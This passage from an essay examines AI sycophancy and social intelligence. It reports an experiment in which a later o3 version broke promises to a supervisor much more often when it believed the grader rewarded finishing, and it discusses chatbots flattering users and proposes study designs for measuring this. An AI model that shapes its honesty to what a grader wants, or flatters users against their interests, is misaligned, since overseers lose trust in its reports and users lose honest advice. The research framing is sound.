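| | Broke the promise when the grader seemed to reward finishing | Broke it when the grader seemed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | 40% | 24% |
| Later version | 87% | 9% |

With more training, the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the model's honesty came to depend much more on what it believed the grader wanted. When the researchers compared the preferences of two parties other than the grader, such as users and developers, the model's tendency to side with either changed comparatively little.

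This training run included no safety training, and the grader was a program marking the model's work, not a person rating a chat. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may track its grader in some settings and not in others. So although the experiment shows that training on scores can produce a model that looks considerate only as long as this raises its score, it doesn't show that chatbots treat users as examiners to be satisfied. Researchers could use the same method on a chat model by making one copy believe that raters like reassurance and another that they like frankness, then checking whether the two copies give the son different advice.

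In a sense, the later version of o3 became better at taking its grader's preferences into account, but the supervisor who had relied on its promise lost out.

### Is flattery a social skill?

One argument is that sycophancy counts against social intelligence because it is adaptation without the wisdom in Thorndike's definition. A friend who tells the son he was right to shout at his sister gives him the answer he wants while ignoring what he needs. This takes very little understanding, since the son's message makes his side obvious and ELIZA could have been given a rule for agreeing with him.

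The opposing argument is that human flatterers are often socially gifted. A courtier has to know what a king is vain about, how much praise he will accept and when he prefers silence. Thorndike's definition also covers *managing* people, and if we credit his confidence man with social intelligence, we should also credit a chatbot that keeps its users happy.

Each argument is right, but about different systems. The courtier's flattery is selective, and he would stop if the king grew tired of it. A chatbot that reassures a user who has just asked for blunt criticism is bad even at flattery. We can therefore check whether the flattery changes with the person. We can also describe the son's quarrel to the chatbot as if a stranger were telling it. If the chatbot correctly says that the son was at fault in that version, but tells the son himself that he was right, it has understood the quarrel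 and is putting that understanding to poor use. If it sides with him in both versions, it has misjudged the quarrel, and its agreement with him shows no skill.

The endorsement rates that Cheng and colleagues report can't distinguish these cases, because they don't show what the models would have told someone else about the same conduct. They do show why approval is weak evidence of social skill, because a wise adviser, a clever flatterer and a program that agrees with everyone could all get high ratings from the same user.

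### Better evidence than a rating

Human approval can be evidence of social skill. Colleagues who say a woman is good with people have probably seen her deal with many, including some who didn't get what they wanted. By contrast, the judges in SocialArena only read a scene, and a chatbot's user usually rates a reply before acting on it.

A better study would randomly assign several hundred people in the middle of a family conflict to a chatbot trained to win approval, a chatbot instructed to be even-handed, a human counsellor or no adviser. Six months later, researchers could find out whether the people in the conflict were on speaking terms, and whether users still thought the advice was good after seeing how things had turned out. They should also survey the other people involved, because those people are affected by what the user does but don't get to rate the chatbot's reply.

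How often people return to a chatbot would be a poor measure of its social skill, since Cheng and colleagues' participants were more eager to return to the one that flattered them. It would be more useful to know whether they had started talking less to friends and relatives.

Outcomes like these depend a lot on luck. Bad advice can turn out well because a sister is forgiving, and a father's death can end a quarrel that no adviser could have settled. Random assignment spreads such luck fairly evenly between large groups, but it can't show whether the advice was right for any one family. Researchers could also have the chatbot record at the start how it expects each user to feel about its advice six months later. A system that understood people well should sometimes correctly predict that a user would dislike its advice at first but be glad of it later, and give the advice anyway.
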